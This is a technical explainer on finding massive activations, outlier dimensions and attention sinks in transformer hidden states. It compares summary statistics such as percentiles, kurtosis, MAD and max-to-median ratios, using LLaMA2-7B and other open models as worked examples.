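# Detecting anomalous units in neural networks from activation statistics

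## Hidden states, activations and what counts as an anomalous unit

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, computes millions of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each text it processes. In most trained transformers, a handful of these activations are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Simple statistics are enough to find them: the few largest values, the median, percentiles and the maximum in each layer. Interpreting these statistics is harder, partly because "anomalous unit" can mean several things.

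The usual example is LLaMA2-7B, an open language model with about seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) fed it short sentences and examined the roughly 40,000 numbers output by one of its middle layers. The median absolute value was about 0.2, while the largest was about 2,000, some 10,000 times the median. At most four numbers stood out in this way. These always appeared at positions 1415 and 2533 in a word's list of numbers, and only for the first word of the text and the first full stop or line break.

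### From a text to a table of numbers

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Many models also put a special marker, the BOS (beginning-of-sequence) token, in front of every text. The model then looks up a list of d numbers, a vector, for each token. From there on it works on a table with T rows, one per token, and d columns. A stack of layers updates the table, and each layer adds its own contribution to what it received:

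$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

The hidden state $h_\ell$ is the table of numbers after layer $\ell$, with one row per token and one column per dimension. Many papers call a dimension a "channel" or "feature dimension". An activation is one number in the table, identified by its layer, token and dimension, and its magnitude is its absolute value. LLaMA2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so a sentence of ten tokens gives 40,960 activations per layer.

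The contribution $F_\ell$ comes from two consecutive blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes positive weights, summing to one, for that token and the earlier ones, then mixes their contents in those proportions. The feed-forward block handles each token separately. It expands the token's vector to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to d numbers. Many people call the numbers inside this block "neurons". Sun and colleagues leave them out and count only the entries of $h_\ell$ as activations. That choice loses little if the aim is to find the largest values. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded both kinds of number in 24 recent open models, and in 22 of them the largest value was in a hidden state.

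Because the formula adds each layer's output to the running sum, a very large number that one layer writes into the table stays there until a later layer adds roughly its negative. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that extreme activations arise in a single layer and the running sum carries them onward. Finding the same large value in thirty layers is therefore closer to finding one anomaly than thirty.

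### Normalization

An activation of 2,000 would swamp the next block if the block received it directly. It does not, because modern language models rescale each token's vector before every attention and feed-forward block. The Llama models use a method from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, known as RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_j = \frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_j, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}$$

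Here x is one row of the hidden state, $g_j$ is the learned gain for dimension j, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The original formula had no ε; *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the Llama version, which includes it. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Multiplying x by ten also multiplies its RMS by ten, so the output of RMSNorm does not change, ignoring ε.

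If a token's 4,096 activations all have magnitude 0.2, their RMS is 0.2, and normalization scales each one to magnitude 1 (before the gains). If one of those activations is instead 2,000, the RMS rises to about 31, so the large entry becomes 64 and the others shrink to about 0.006. An activation of 4,000 would also become 64. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that the limit is the square root of d. The next block therefore receives a vector of moderate size in which one or a few entries account for nearly all the magnitude and the token's ordinary content has almost vanished.

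The size of an activation therefore depends heavily on where one measures it. The same token has an activation of 2,000 in the hidden state and a value of 64 just after normalization. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) point out that scale has almost no effect on the model's output but does affect training, because the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, shrinks in proportion to 1/RMS as it passes back through the normalization.

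### A single activation, a column or a row

The hidden state is a table, and anomalies can be sought in its cells, columns or rows. Papers on "outliers" cover all three, sometimes without making the distinction clear, and no single statistic works for all of them.

**Cells.** A massive activation is a single activation far larger than nearly all others in its hidden state, usually at one of a few tokens and dimensions. The natural statistic is its magnitude, set against some typical magnitude. Sun and colleagues offer a working rule, which they call loose, and later papers still start from it. Under this Sun criterion an activation a is massive if its magnitude is above 100 and is also about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state, or more:

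$$|a| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|a|}{\mathrm{median}(|h_\ell|)} \gtrsim 1000$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the median is 0.2, so the second condition requires a magnitude of about 200, which makes the first redundant. The first condition's floor of 100 matters only when the median is below 0.1. Sun and colleagues take the median over the whole table, whereas Chen and colleagues take it over only the token that holds the large value. McClendon and colleagues note that small models show the same pattern at lower values, which the fixed thresholds miss, and instead take the largest activation at the relevant token.

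**Columns.** An outlier dimension is a dimension whose values are large at many tokens and layers. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) described such dimensions, which they call "outlier features", in *LLM.int8()*, while trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers. In models with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlying values per text, all within six dimensions. These values need not be huge, since the cutoff was a magnitude of 6. The dimension is abnormal because its large values persist, so the statistic has to count the tokens and layers at which the dimension exceeds some cutoff. A maximum would not work, because a single extreme value can make it high. An outlier dimension can also occur in a model without massive activations. Sun and colleagues found no massive activations in a vision transformer, a model that treats patches of an image as its tokens, although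 its dimension 927 was uniformly large across all tokens.

An anomalous **row** is a token whose whole vector is unusually long. The statistic is the vector's length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and equals its RMS times the square root of d. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that most patches in the vision model DINOv2 had a length between 0 and 100, while 2.37% were above 150, mostly patches of uniform background. In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) measured the first token in the second layer of the language model LLaMA2-7B. Its average length rose from 3.49 before the feed-forward block to 932.25 after it, while an ordinary later token averaged 46.88 in that layer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the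 first token is also close to ten times as long as the others in the older GPT-2 models, though the gap largely disappears in versions without LayerNorm.

A massive activation always makes its token long, because a vector is at least as long as its largest entry, but a long token need not contain a massive activation. A vector of 4,096 entries that all have magnitude 2 has length 128, and so does a vector with a single entry of 128 and zeros elsewhere. Long tokens in real models fall between these extremes. When McClendon and colleagues deleted the largest activation at one such token, the token's RMS changed by only about 5%, because other entries were also large. They also observed that the ratio of the largest activation to the median can rise during training while the largest activation falls, because the median falls faster.

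### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They found that several language models put a lot of attention weight on the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens were just line breaks. Their explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant, and the first tokens are the ones that all later tokens can attend to.

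An attention sink is a property of attention weights, not of the hidden state, so it needs its own measurement. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but carries little information. A token meets the first condition if the total attention it receives from all tokens exceeds the average total by some large factor, for example 1,000. A factor of 1,000 is strict because the weights each token assigns sum to one, so the average total is always exactly 1 and no total can exceed the number of tokens. No token can qualify in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, and in a text of 4,096 tokens a sink must receive about a quarter of all the attention.

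Attention sinks, massive activations and tokens with long vectors often occur together. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a strong correlation between high attention to the first token and the length of that token's vector in early layers. But sinks and massive activations need not occur together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports training a Llama-style model from scratch with and without an extra normalization step after each block. The extra step reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the measure of how common sinks are hardly changed (46.0% against 44.7%). A sink is therefore a reason to check for massive activations, but not proof of them.

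### Why anyone looks for them

These values need a deliberate search partly because they are rare. Sun and colleagues often find fewer than ten massive activations among tens of millions. Even in the small LLaMA2-7B example, a random sample of 1,000 of the 40,000 activations would include none of the four large ones about nine times in ten.

The model may also depend on its massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set just four activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 5.47 to infinity on one standard set of texts. Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. Newer designs show a similar dependence. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that replace most of their attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. Deleting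 the four largest values at the input of each remaining full-attention layer cut average accuracy on test tasks by 21.9% to 63.6%. Transformers don't necessarily need massive activations to work, since the retrained model with the extra normalization step predicted text slightly better than the original (perplexity 9.8 against 10.1). It is safer to conclude that a model that develops these values during training comes to rely on them.

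An extreme activation also distorts other calculations. In the token from the normalization example, the single entry of 2,000 raises the average magnitude from 0.2 to about 0.7, which no longer describes a typical entry among the 4,096. It distorts similarity measures even more. Researchers often compare two tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have an entry of 2,000 in the same dimension and values around 0.2 everywhere else, their similarity is above 0.999 even if they disagree in every other dimension. Sun and colleagues cite an early example from 2021, in which Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dimensions of GPT-2, with activations up to 3,000, dominated several standard similarity measures.

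The most practical problem is rounding. Quantization means storing or computing numbers with few bits, so that many values share one rounding scale. In the most common 8-bit method, as Dettmers and colleagues describe it, the largest magnitude in the table maps to 127 and everything else rounds to a whole number on that scale. With a maximum of 2,000, one step is nearly 16, and every activation below about 8 becomes zero. In LLaMA2-7B, that would round almost the entire hidden state to zero. Among the models Chen and colleagues measured, the largest activation ranges from the low hundreds to 696,320 in Google's Gemma3-27B-it, where one step would be about 5,500.

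## What each summary statistic shows on one hidden state

Sun and colleagues list enough values from one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B to work out all the common summary statistics by hand. These are its magnitudes by rank:

| Rank from the top | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,622 |
| 2 | 1,547 |
| 3 | 802 |
| 4 | 477.3 |
| 5 | 156.9 |
| 10 | 45.7 |
| 100 | 10.6 |
| 400 (top 1%) | 1.1 |
| 4,000 (top 10%) | 0.6 |
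| 20,000 (median) | 0.2 |

Sun and colleagues do not give a size for this hidden state, so the last three ranks assume it has 40,000 activations, about as many as in the short-sentence example above. Several results below also depend on values that the list skips. Each skipped value must lie between its listed neighbors, which puts firm bounds on these results, so some are given as ranges.

Four of these values are clearly massive activations by the Sun criterion, which matches the count Sun and colleagues give. The fifth is borderline because it is above 100 but only about 785 times the median. The median is rounded to 0.2, so it could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, which puts the true ratio between about 630 and 1,050.

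### The largest values and the gaps between them

A list of the k largest magnitudes is the most direct statistic, and it includes every extreme value if k is large enough. Sun and colleagues plot the three largest magnitudes in their layer-by-layer charts, which would omit the fourth massive activation in this hidden state.

One way to separate extreme values from ordinary ones is to set a threshold. McClendon and colleagues instead sort the magnitudes of one token and find the largest ratio between two neighbors, which they call isolation. Isolation is near 1 when the values form a continuum and large when a few stand apart. In the LLaMA2-7B list, which covers the whole hidden state, the ratios of the top four values to the next value down are 1.7, 1.9, 1.7 and 3.0. The largest ratio is modest and comes after the fourth value, where Sun and colleagues also place the cutoff.

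The same table has two more models, and the methods give different results for one of them. In LLaMA2-13B, the top three magnitudes are 1,264, 781 and 51. The second is 15 times the third, so any reasonable rule finds two extremes. In Mistral's open model Mixtral-8x7B, the top five are 7,100, 5,296, 1,014.5, 467.8 and 302.8, and the median is 0.3. The largest gap among these comes after the second value, so a rule based on that gap finds two massive activations in this hidden state. But all five are more than 1,000 times the median, so a rule with that threshold finds at least five.

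### Percentiles

A percentile depends only on rank. If p is the fraction of values below it, the percentile sits at rank (1 − p)N from the top of N values. It can show k outliers only if that rank falls among them:

$$(1-p)\,N \lesssim k$$

The 99th percentile of 40,000 values is the 400th largest, which is 1.1 here. The 99.9th percentile is the 40th largest, which lies between 10.6 and 45.7. It would be the same if the four largest values were 50 or 50 million. A chart that cuts off its axis at the 99.9th percentile would leave out every massive activation in the hidden state. A percentile includes them only from about the 99.99th, which is the fourth-largest value.

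Longer texts require an even higher percentile to reach the massive activations. A text of 4,096 tokens still has at most four of them, but it has 4,096 × 4,096 (about 16.8 million) activations in total, so reaching them takes roughly the 99.99998th percentile.

Pooling many texts affects the two statistics differently. Chen and colleagues ran 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens in total, through each of their models. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the largest magnitude they report is 13,248 and the 100th largest is still 12,224, while the top 1% value is only 3.94. The 100 largest values are probably all this high because many texts contribute their own copy of the same extreme activation. These values may therefore all come from a single dimension at a single kind of token, and the top 1% value still doesn't reflect them.

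### The mean, the root mean square and shares of energy

The four extremes add up to 5,448, but averaged over 40,000 activations they add only about 0.14 to the mean magnitude. The other activations average between 0.18 and 0.64, so the overall mean lies between 0.31 and 0.78. A mean in that range looks unremarkable, even though one value is above 2,600.

The root mean square (RMS) gives large values much more weight because it squares each activation. The four extremes raise the RMS of the whole hidden state to about 16. Without them, it would be between 1.1 and 3.0. Only a handful of the 40,000 activations have a magnitude near or above 16, so the RMS no longer describes a typical value.

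A more informative way to use the squares is to ask who contributes them. Mao and colleagues define the energy of an entry as its share of the sum of squares:

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}$$

The four extremes hold between 96.6% and 99.5% of the energy in the LLaMA2-7B example. The largest alone holds about two thirds.

*SignRot* (Gim, Kim et al., 2026) uses this share to test for massive outliers. A token passes if the square of its largest value exceeds the sum of the squares of its other values, that largest value is at least half the largest magnitude in the layer, and the layer's largest magnitude is at least 100. The token containing the 2,622 passes regardless of which other extreme values it contains, because the square of 2,622 is larger than the sum of all the other squares in the hidden state.

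The energy test and the Sun criterion often disagree because the energy test compares a value with the total, while the Sun criterion compares it with a typical value. Gim and colleagues compared the two tests inside the feed-forward block, just before it shrinks its widened vector back to normal size. In the last layer of LLaMA3-8B, the Sun criterion selected 3.19 tokens per 2,048-token text and the energy test only 0.12. In layer 30 of Mistral-7B, the Sun criterion selected none and the energy test 2.85. A token with several huge values can pass the Sun criterion even though no single value dominates, and a value below the Sun thresholds can still outweigh everything else in its token.

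### Kurtosis

Kurtosis condenses the concentration of energy into one number. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}$$

Here μ is the mean of the signed values. A Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a higher value means that rare, large deviations account for more of the spread. The LLaMA2-7B hidden state has a kurtosis of about 20,000.

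That number is easier to read with the energy shares. The mean of the signed values is negligible here, and without it the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = N\sum_i p_i^2$$

If m values share all the energy equally, the sum is 1/m and the kurtosis is N/m. Two equal outliers among 40,000 values would therefore produce a kurtosis of 20,000. The hidden state has four outliers, but they are very unequal in size.

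The formula also shows that kurtosis cannot exceed N, so its size depends on how many numbers go into it. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) considers a vector of D entries, one of size D and the rest Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and finds a kurtosis of about D − 4. A wider model will therefore tend to have a higher kurtosis even if its outlier is just as dominant. In a 2,048-dimensional GPT-2 model trained for the paper, the first token's kurtosis averaged 1,657 across layers. This is far below 20,000 but is 81% of the maximum for a vector of that length, compared with about 50% in the LLaMA2-7B example.

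Papers also compute kurtosis over different sets of values. Kaul and colleagues compute it separately for each token. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first take the RMS of each dimension over all tokens, then compute the kurtosis of those RMS values. Their version ranges from 1, when all dimensions have the same RMS, to the number of dimensions. It is useful for finding outlier dimensions, but it does not separate them from massive activations. In a text of ten tokens, a dimension with a value of 2,622 at one token and zero elsewhere has an RMS of 829, the same as a dimension with a value of 829 at every token.

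Mao and colleagues measure concentration with entropy instead:

$$R(x) = \log d + \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i$$

R is zero when all d entries have equal magnitude and log d when only one entry is nonzero. Computed over all 40,000 values in the example, R is between 9.4 and 9.7, out of a maximum of 10.6. The largest value dominates R less than it dominates kurtosis because R doesn't square the shares.

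None of these measures depends on position. Shuffling the 40,000 numbers among the tokens and dimensions would not change the mean, the RMS or the kurtosis of the whole hidden state. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore uses kurtosis only for the size of outliers and adds separate measures for their structure. One is persistence, the fraction of layers in which the same dimension is the top outlier. Another is the dimension's magnitude on the first token divided by its magnitude over all tokens, which is above 1 when the outlier is larger at the start of the text.

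### Masking

The classical way to flag an outlier is to count how many standard deviations it lies from the mean. But outliers inflate the standard deviation, and can inflate it so much that they or other outliers no longer stand out, an effect statisticians call masking.

Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, give an example in which someone measures a length five times and gets 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28, but writes down the fourth as 63.1. The mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. The wrong value is only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, well under the usual cutoff of 2.5. No value in a sample of five could reach that cutoff, because a value in a sample of n can lie at most (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.79 for n = 5.

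With 40,000 values, that limit is about 200, so masking cannot hide the most extreme activations. The standard deviation of the LLaMA2-7B hidden state is about 16, nearly equal to its RMS because the mean is close to zero. The largest activation is more than 160 standard deviations out. The tenth largest, at 45.7, is less than three standard deviations out, so a rule that flags values beyond three flags at most nine. Without the four most extreme activations, the standard deviation falls to 3.0 or less. The value that was tenth largest is then at least 15 standard deviations from zero, and the same rule flags at least 96 of the remaining activations, up from at most five.

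*Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) still uses a three-standard-deviation rule, which it applies to transformers that generate video. It flags a dimension if its peak magnitude over all tokens is more than three standard deviations above the average peak across dimensions, and calls it massive if the peak is also more than 50 times that average. In one block of the model Wan2.1-1.3B, dimension 1188 peaks at 45.4, which is 58 times the average, while dimension 71 reaches only 4.9, or 6 times the average, and counts as "weak". Dimension 1188 is included in the mean and standard deviation, which raises the threshold, so outliers slightly weaker than dimension 71 may go unflagged. The factor of 58 is also not comparable with the factors of thousands in LLaMA2-7B, because it is relative to the average peak rather than to a typical activation.

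### The median absolute deviation

In robust statistics, the branch of statistics that deals with masking, the breakdown point measures how easily outliers can spoil an estimate. It is the smallest fraction of the data that one has to replace to push the estimate arbitrarily far. With n values, the breakdown point is 1/n for the mean and the standard deviation, because replacing a single value is enough, and about 50% for the median, which is the best possible.

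A high percentile falls in between. The 99.9th percentile of 40,000 values does not grow without limit until 40 of them do, so its breakdown point is 0.1%. The rank rule explains both why the percentile resists a few extreme values and why it fails to show them.

Good outlier detection combines a robust yardstick with the individual values. The standard yardstick is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Take the median, find how far each value lies from it, and take the median of those distances:

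$$\mathrm{MAD} = 1.4826 \cdot \underset{i}{\mathrm{median}}\,\bigl|x_i - \underset{j}{\mathrm{median}}(x_j)\bigr|$$

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD equal to the standard deviation when the data are Gaussian. The MAD's breakdown point is also 50%. In the five-length example, the MAD is 0.044 with or without the wrong value, and that value lies 1,277.5 MADs from the median.

If positive and negative activations roughly balance, the median of the signed values is close to zero and the MAD is 1.4826 × 0.2, or about 0.3. The largest activation is then about 8,800 MADs from the median, the tenth largest about 154 and the hundredth largest about 36, so the largest activations do not mask the smaller outliers. Under the same assumption, the max-to-median ratio is this robust score times 1.4826, and the Sun criterion's factor of 1,000 corresponds to a cutoff of about 674 MADs.

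The usual cutoff of 2.5 would be useless here because it would flag every activation with a magnitude above about 0.74, or between 400 and 4,000 activations. Even Gaussian noise would put about 500 of 40,000 values past this cutoff, so a sensible cutoff has to account for the number of values.

### How large a maximum is ordinary

For a Gaussian variable, the chance of a value beyond t standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among N independent values, the largest should therefore lie near the point where N times that chance drops to one:

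$$N e^{-t^2/2} \approx 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}$$

If the values are Gaussian, the largest magnitude is about 4.6 standard deviations for the short text, with 40,000 values, and 5.8 for the long one, with 16.8 million. The median magnitude is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the max-to-median ratio is about 7 for the short text and 9 for the long one, even with no anomaly. The ratio in LLaMA2-7B is about 13,000.

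Comparing the other ranks with the same baseline shows where the hidden state stops looking ordinary:

| Rank among 40,000 | Multiple of the median in LLaMA2-7B | Same rank in Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13,110 | about 7 |
| 10 | 229 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 53 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

At the top 10% and top 1%, the activations are only slightly more spread out than Gaussian noise. They depart from the Gaussian pattern somewhere between the 400th and the 100th largest value, well before the four massive activations. The hidden state therefore has perhaps a few hundred unusually large values ranking below those four, which a list of the top five does not show and the standard deviation masks.

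The baseline is only a rough guide, because real activations are neither Gaussian nor independent. Token vectors can also differ in norm. Suppose a text has ten tokens whose activations are all Gaussian noise, but one token's entries are ten times as large as the others'. The max-to-median ratio then rises to about 54, although no dimension is special and no activation is unusual for its own token. A ratio of 50 may therefore come from one token with a large norm. A ratio of 13,000 would require a far larger difference in norm.

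The maximum also depends on the amount of data, since adding texts can only raise it or leave it the same. In Gaussian noise it rises slowly, from 4.6 to 5.8 standard deviations for about 420 times as many values. Comparisons of two models' maxima should therefore use the same amount of text for both. The amount of text matters less for massive activations than for noise, because they take nearly the same value every time. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141. Chen and colleagues checked how much the maximum varies in four of their models by repeating the measurement on random subsets of 1,000 or 2,000 texts instead of 5,000. The standard deviation across subsets was at most 10.1% of the mean with 1,000 texts and at most 8.2% with 2,000.

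### Rotating the coordinates

Nearly all of these statistics also depend on the vector's coordinate system. An arrow of length 1 along the horizontal axis has coordinates (1, 0). Rotating it by 45 degrees changes them to (0.71, 0.71). Its length is still 1, but its largest coordinate is smaller and neither coordinate is zero.

The effect is much greater in 4,096 dimensions. A rotation can distribute a single entry of 2,622 evenly over all coordinates, which leaves 2,622/64, or about 41, in each. Kaul and colleagues give a formula for the new maximum when the other entries are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. For an outlier of size α it is about

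$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{D}} + \sqrt{2\ln D}$$

The second term is the Gaussian maximum given above. With noise at the scale of LLaMA2-7B, the result is about 42. The token's hidden state has the same norm as before, but its max-to-median ratio has fallen from about 13,000 to nearly 1.

Gim and colleagues report a real case, again from inside a feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B and not from a hidden state. The token's vector has 11,008 entries, and one of them, at 1,510, holds about 99.85% of the energy. They applied a randomized Hadamard transform, a rotation whose matrix entries all have the same magnitude and random signs. The variance stayed at 207.4, but every entry now had a magnitude between 13.1 and 15.6, so the rotated vector had no visible outlier. By the energy formula, kurtosis fell from about 11,000 to about 1, the lowest value possible.

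Running the same rotation backwards turns that flat vector into one with an entry of 1,510, so a rotation can create outliers as well as remove them. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves that the maximum after a Hadamard rotation is at most √d times the mean magnitude before it. With 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees a smaller maximum only if the old one was more than 64 times the mean magnitude, which rules out an ordinary token with a max-to-mean ratio of 5.

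This would matter less if the network itself required particular coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) argue in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that it mostly does not. Every block reads the hidden state through one weight matrix and writes to it through another, so one can rotate the hidden state, undo the rotation in the weights and get the same outputs. When they tried this on a 200-million-parameter model whose RMSNorm used one gain for all dimensions, the model's prediction error hardly changed. Ordinary RMSNorm has a separate gain for each dimension, but one can absorb those gains into the weights that follow before rotating.

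Elhage and colleagues reason that if the coordinates were arbitrary, each feature the model represents would point in a random direction. A random direction in many dimensions has entries that look Gaussian, so the kurtosis of a token's hidden state should be 3. They found that it was far higher in most layers, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the same hidden states. High kurtosis is therefore evidence that something in training favors the stored coordinates, and they provisionally attribute this to the optimizer. A kurtosis of 3 does not show that the coordinates are arbitrary, because the features themselves could happen to be Gaussian and give a kurtosis of 3 in any coordinates.

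An unusually long token stays long however the coordinates are rotated, but a massive activation or an outlier dimension exists only relative to a particular set of coordinates. Finding one therefore depends on the coordinates that the network's design and training happened to produce. Those coordinates still matter in practice because rounding is applied to the values stored in them.

The table gives each statistic's value for the LLaMA2-7B hidden state.

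| Statistic | Value here | What it registers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k magnitudes | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | The size of each extreme | Positions, and any extremes after the k-th |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.6 to 45.7 | The lower edge of the top 40 values | How large the values above it are |
| Median magnitude | 0.2 | A typical activation | The size of everything in the upper half |
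| Mean magnitude | 0.31 to 0.78 | The total magnitude | A few extremes among many values |
| RMS | About 16 | The total energy, in any coordinates | Whether one value or thousands produce it |
| Largest energy share | About two thirds | Dominance by a single value | Absolute size |
| Kurtosis | About 20,000 | Concentration of energy in few values | Positions and absolute size; its ceiling rises with N |
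| Distance in standard deviations | Under 3 for the tenth value | The most extreme outliers | Lesser outliers, through masking |
| Distance in MADs | About 154 for the tenth value | Outliers at every rank | Absolute size |
| Max-to-median ratio | About 13,000 | The distance from typical to largest | The number of extremes, and whether a change comes from the maximum or the median |

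## How median-based views mislead

Most papers on massive activations compare the largest value with the median, which is sensible because the median has the highest possible breakdown point, so a few outliers barely move it. If the ordinary values are roughly Gaussian, setting the four massive activations in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state to zero would lower the median magnitude by about 0.00005. It would lower the mean magnitude by roughly a fifth to two fifths.

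Dividing by the median also makes hidden states of different scale comparable. A magnitude of 400 would be the fifth largest value in the LLaMA2-7B list but close to ordinary in Google's Gemma3-4B-it, where Chen and colleagues report a top 10% value of 461. The Sun criterion's floor of 100 would flag more than a tenth of Gemma3-4B-it's activations if it were applied without the median.

The median cannot reveal outliers because they do not move it, and the ratio of an activation to the median can change because the median does. Papers also differ in which activations they include in the median, and that choice alone can change whether a unit is classified as anomalous.

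### A flat line

Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in LLaMA2-7B appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. A chart of each layer's median would not show the change at either layer. When the massive activations appear, at most four values out of 40,000 cross the median, which shifts the median by only 0.00005. The median may still drift from layer to layer for other reasons.

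Sun and colleagues therefore plot the median beside the three largest magnitudes. A linear axis can still hide changes in the median. If the axis is 10 centimeters tall and reaches 2,622, a median of 0.2 sits less than a hundredth of a millimeter above zero. It could double, halving the max-to-median ratio, without a visible change. On a logarithmic axis, the vertical gap between the maximum and median curves is the logarithm of their ratio, so one chart shows all three.

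Taking the median over texts instead of over a layer can also hide rare extreme values. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) looks for outlier dimensions in eight open language models by taking each dimension's median over 50,000 samples. A dimension counts if that median is among the top 1% of all magnitudes in the layer. In the models' last layers, this rule picks out between 4 and 36 dimensions out of several thousand. A dimension has to be extreme in about half of the samples to pass, which suits the paper's purpose, because an outlier dimension should be large most of the time. But a dimension that reaches 2,000 at a single token per text and is ordinary elsewhere, as dimension 1415 nearly is in LLaMA2-7B, could reach two million at that token without affecting the result.

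### Which activations the median covers

Chen and colleagues present their rule as Sun and colleagues', but they take the median over only the token that holds the peak instead of the whole hidden state. The max-to-median ratio has been changed in the same way. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) defines it over the whole hidden state. McClendon and colleagues, a group with three of the same authors, cite that definition but compute the ratio within the attention sink's token.

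Other papers leave unclear which activations the median covers. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the criterion but refers only to "the median activation magnitude". *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) takes the median over "the hidden states of the model", which could mean one layer or all of them.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B shows how much depends on the median. Its largest activation is 7,968, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) independently reports a maximum of around 8,000, so the peak value is not in doubt. The median magnitude within the token that holds the peak is 13.9, which gives a ratio of about 574. Chen and colleagues list the model as one of four, out of 24, that fail the Sun criterion.

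The same row of the table gives a top 10% value of 1.37. If that value describes the whole layer, the layer's median is at most 1.37, because 90% of its activations are at or below that value. The ratio is then at least 7,968 / 1.37, or about 5,800, and the model passes easily.

This is an inference, because the paper defines the set for the median but not for the percentiles. It describes recording running percentile estimates for each component over all the texts, which fits the whole-layer reading. If the percentiles came from a different layer than the peak, the bound would not hold. Checking the measurement code that Chen and colleagues released would show which set the percentiles use.

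The two ratios differ by a factor with a meaning of its own:

$$\frac{\max}{\mathrm{median}_{\text{layer}}} = \frac{\max}{\mathrm{median}_{\text{token}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{median}_{\text{token}}}{\mathrm{median}_{\text{layer}}}$$

The first factor on the right measures how far the peak stands out within its own token, and the second measures how large that token's typical entry is compared with a typical activation in the layer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B they are about 574 and at least 10. Chen and colleagues describe the model's activations as large but relatively dense. That is accurate for this token, whose typical entries are also large, but its peak is still thousands of times larger than a typical activation in the layer. Choosing a rounding scale for the whole layer requires the ratio on the left, while judging whether one dimension dominates a token requires the first factor on the right.

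Unlike the token median, the whole-layer median depends on the length of the text. In a one-token text, the two medians are identical. As the text grows, ordinary tokens make up more of the table and pull the layer median toward their own level. A model like Qwen2.5-1.5B could therefore fail the Sun criterion on a one-word prompt and pass it on a paragraph, even with the same peak.

### Columns out of order

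A reader can often tell from the published numbers alone when statistics in the same row come from different sets of activations. Within one set of magnitudes, the median cannot exceed the top 10% value, which cannot exceed the top 1% value. In Qwen2.5-1.5B's row, the median (13.9) is above both the top 10% value (1.37) and the top 1% value (3.72), so it must come from a different set of activations than the other two.

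The same happens across much of the table. In 13 of the 24 rows the median is larger than the top 10% value, and in five of those it is larger than the top 1% value as well:

| Model | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median of the peak's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.72 | 1.37 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.94 | 1.37 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.348 | 0.099 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.7 | 3.61 | 12.4 |
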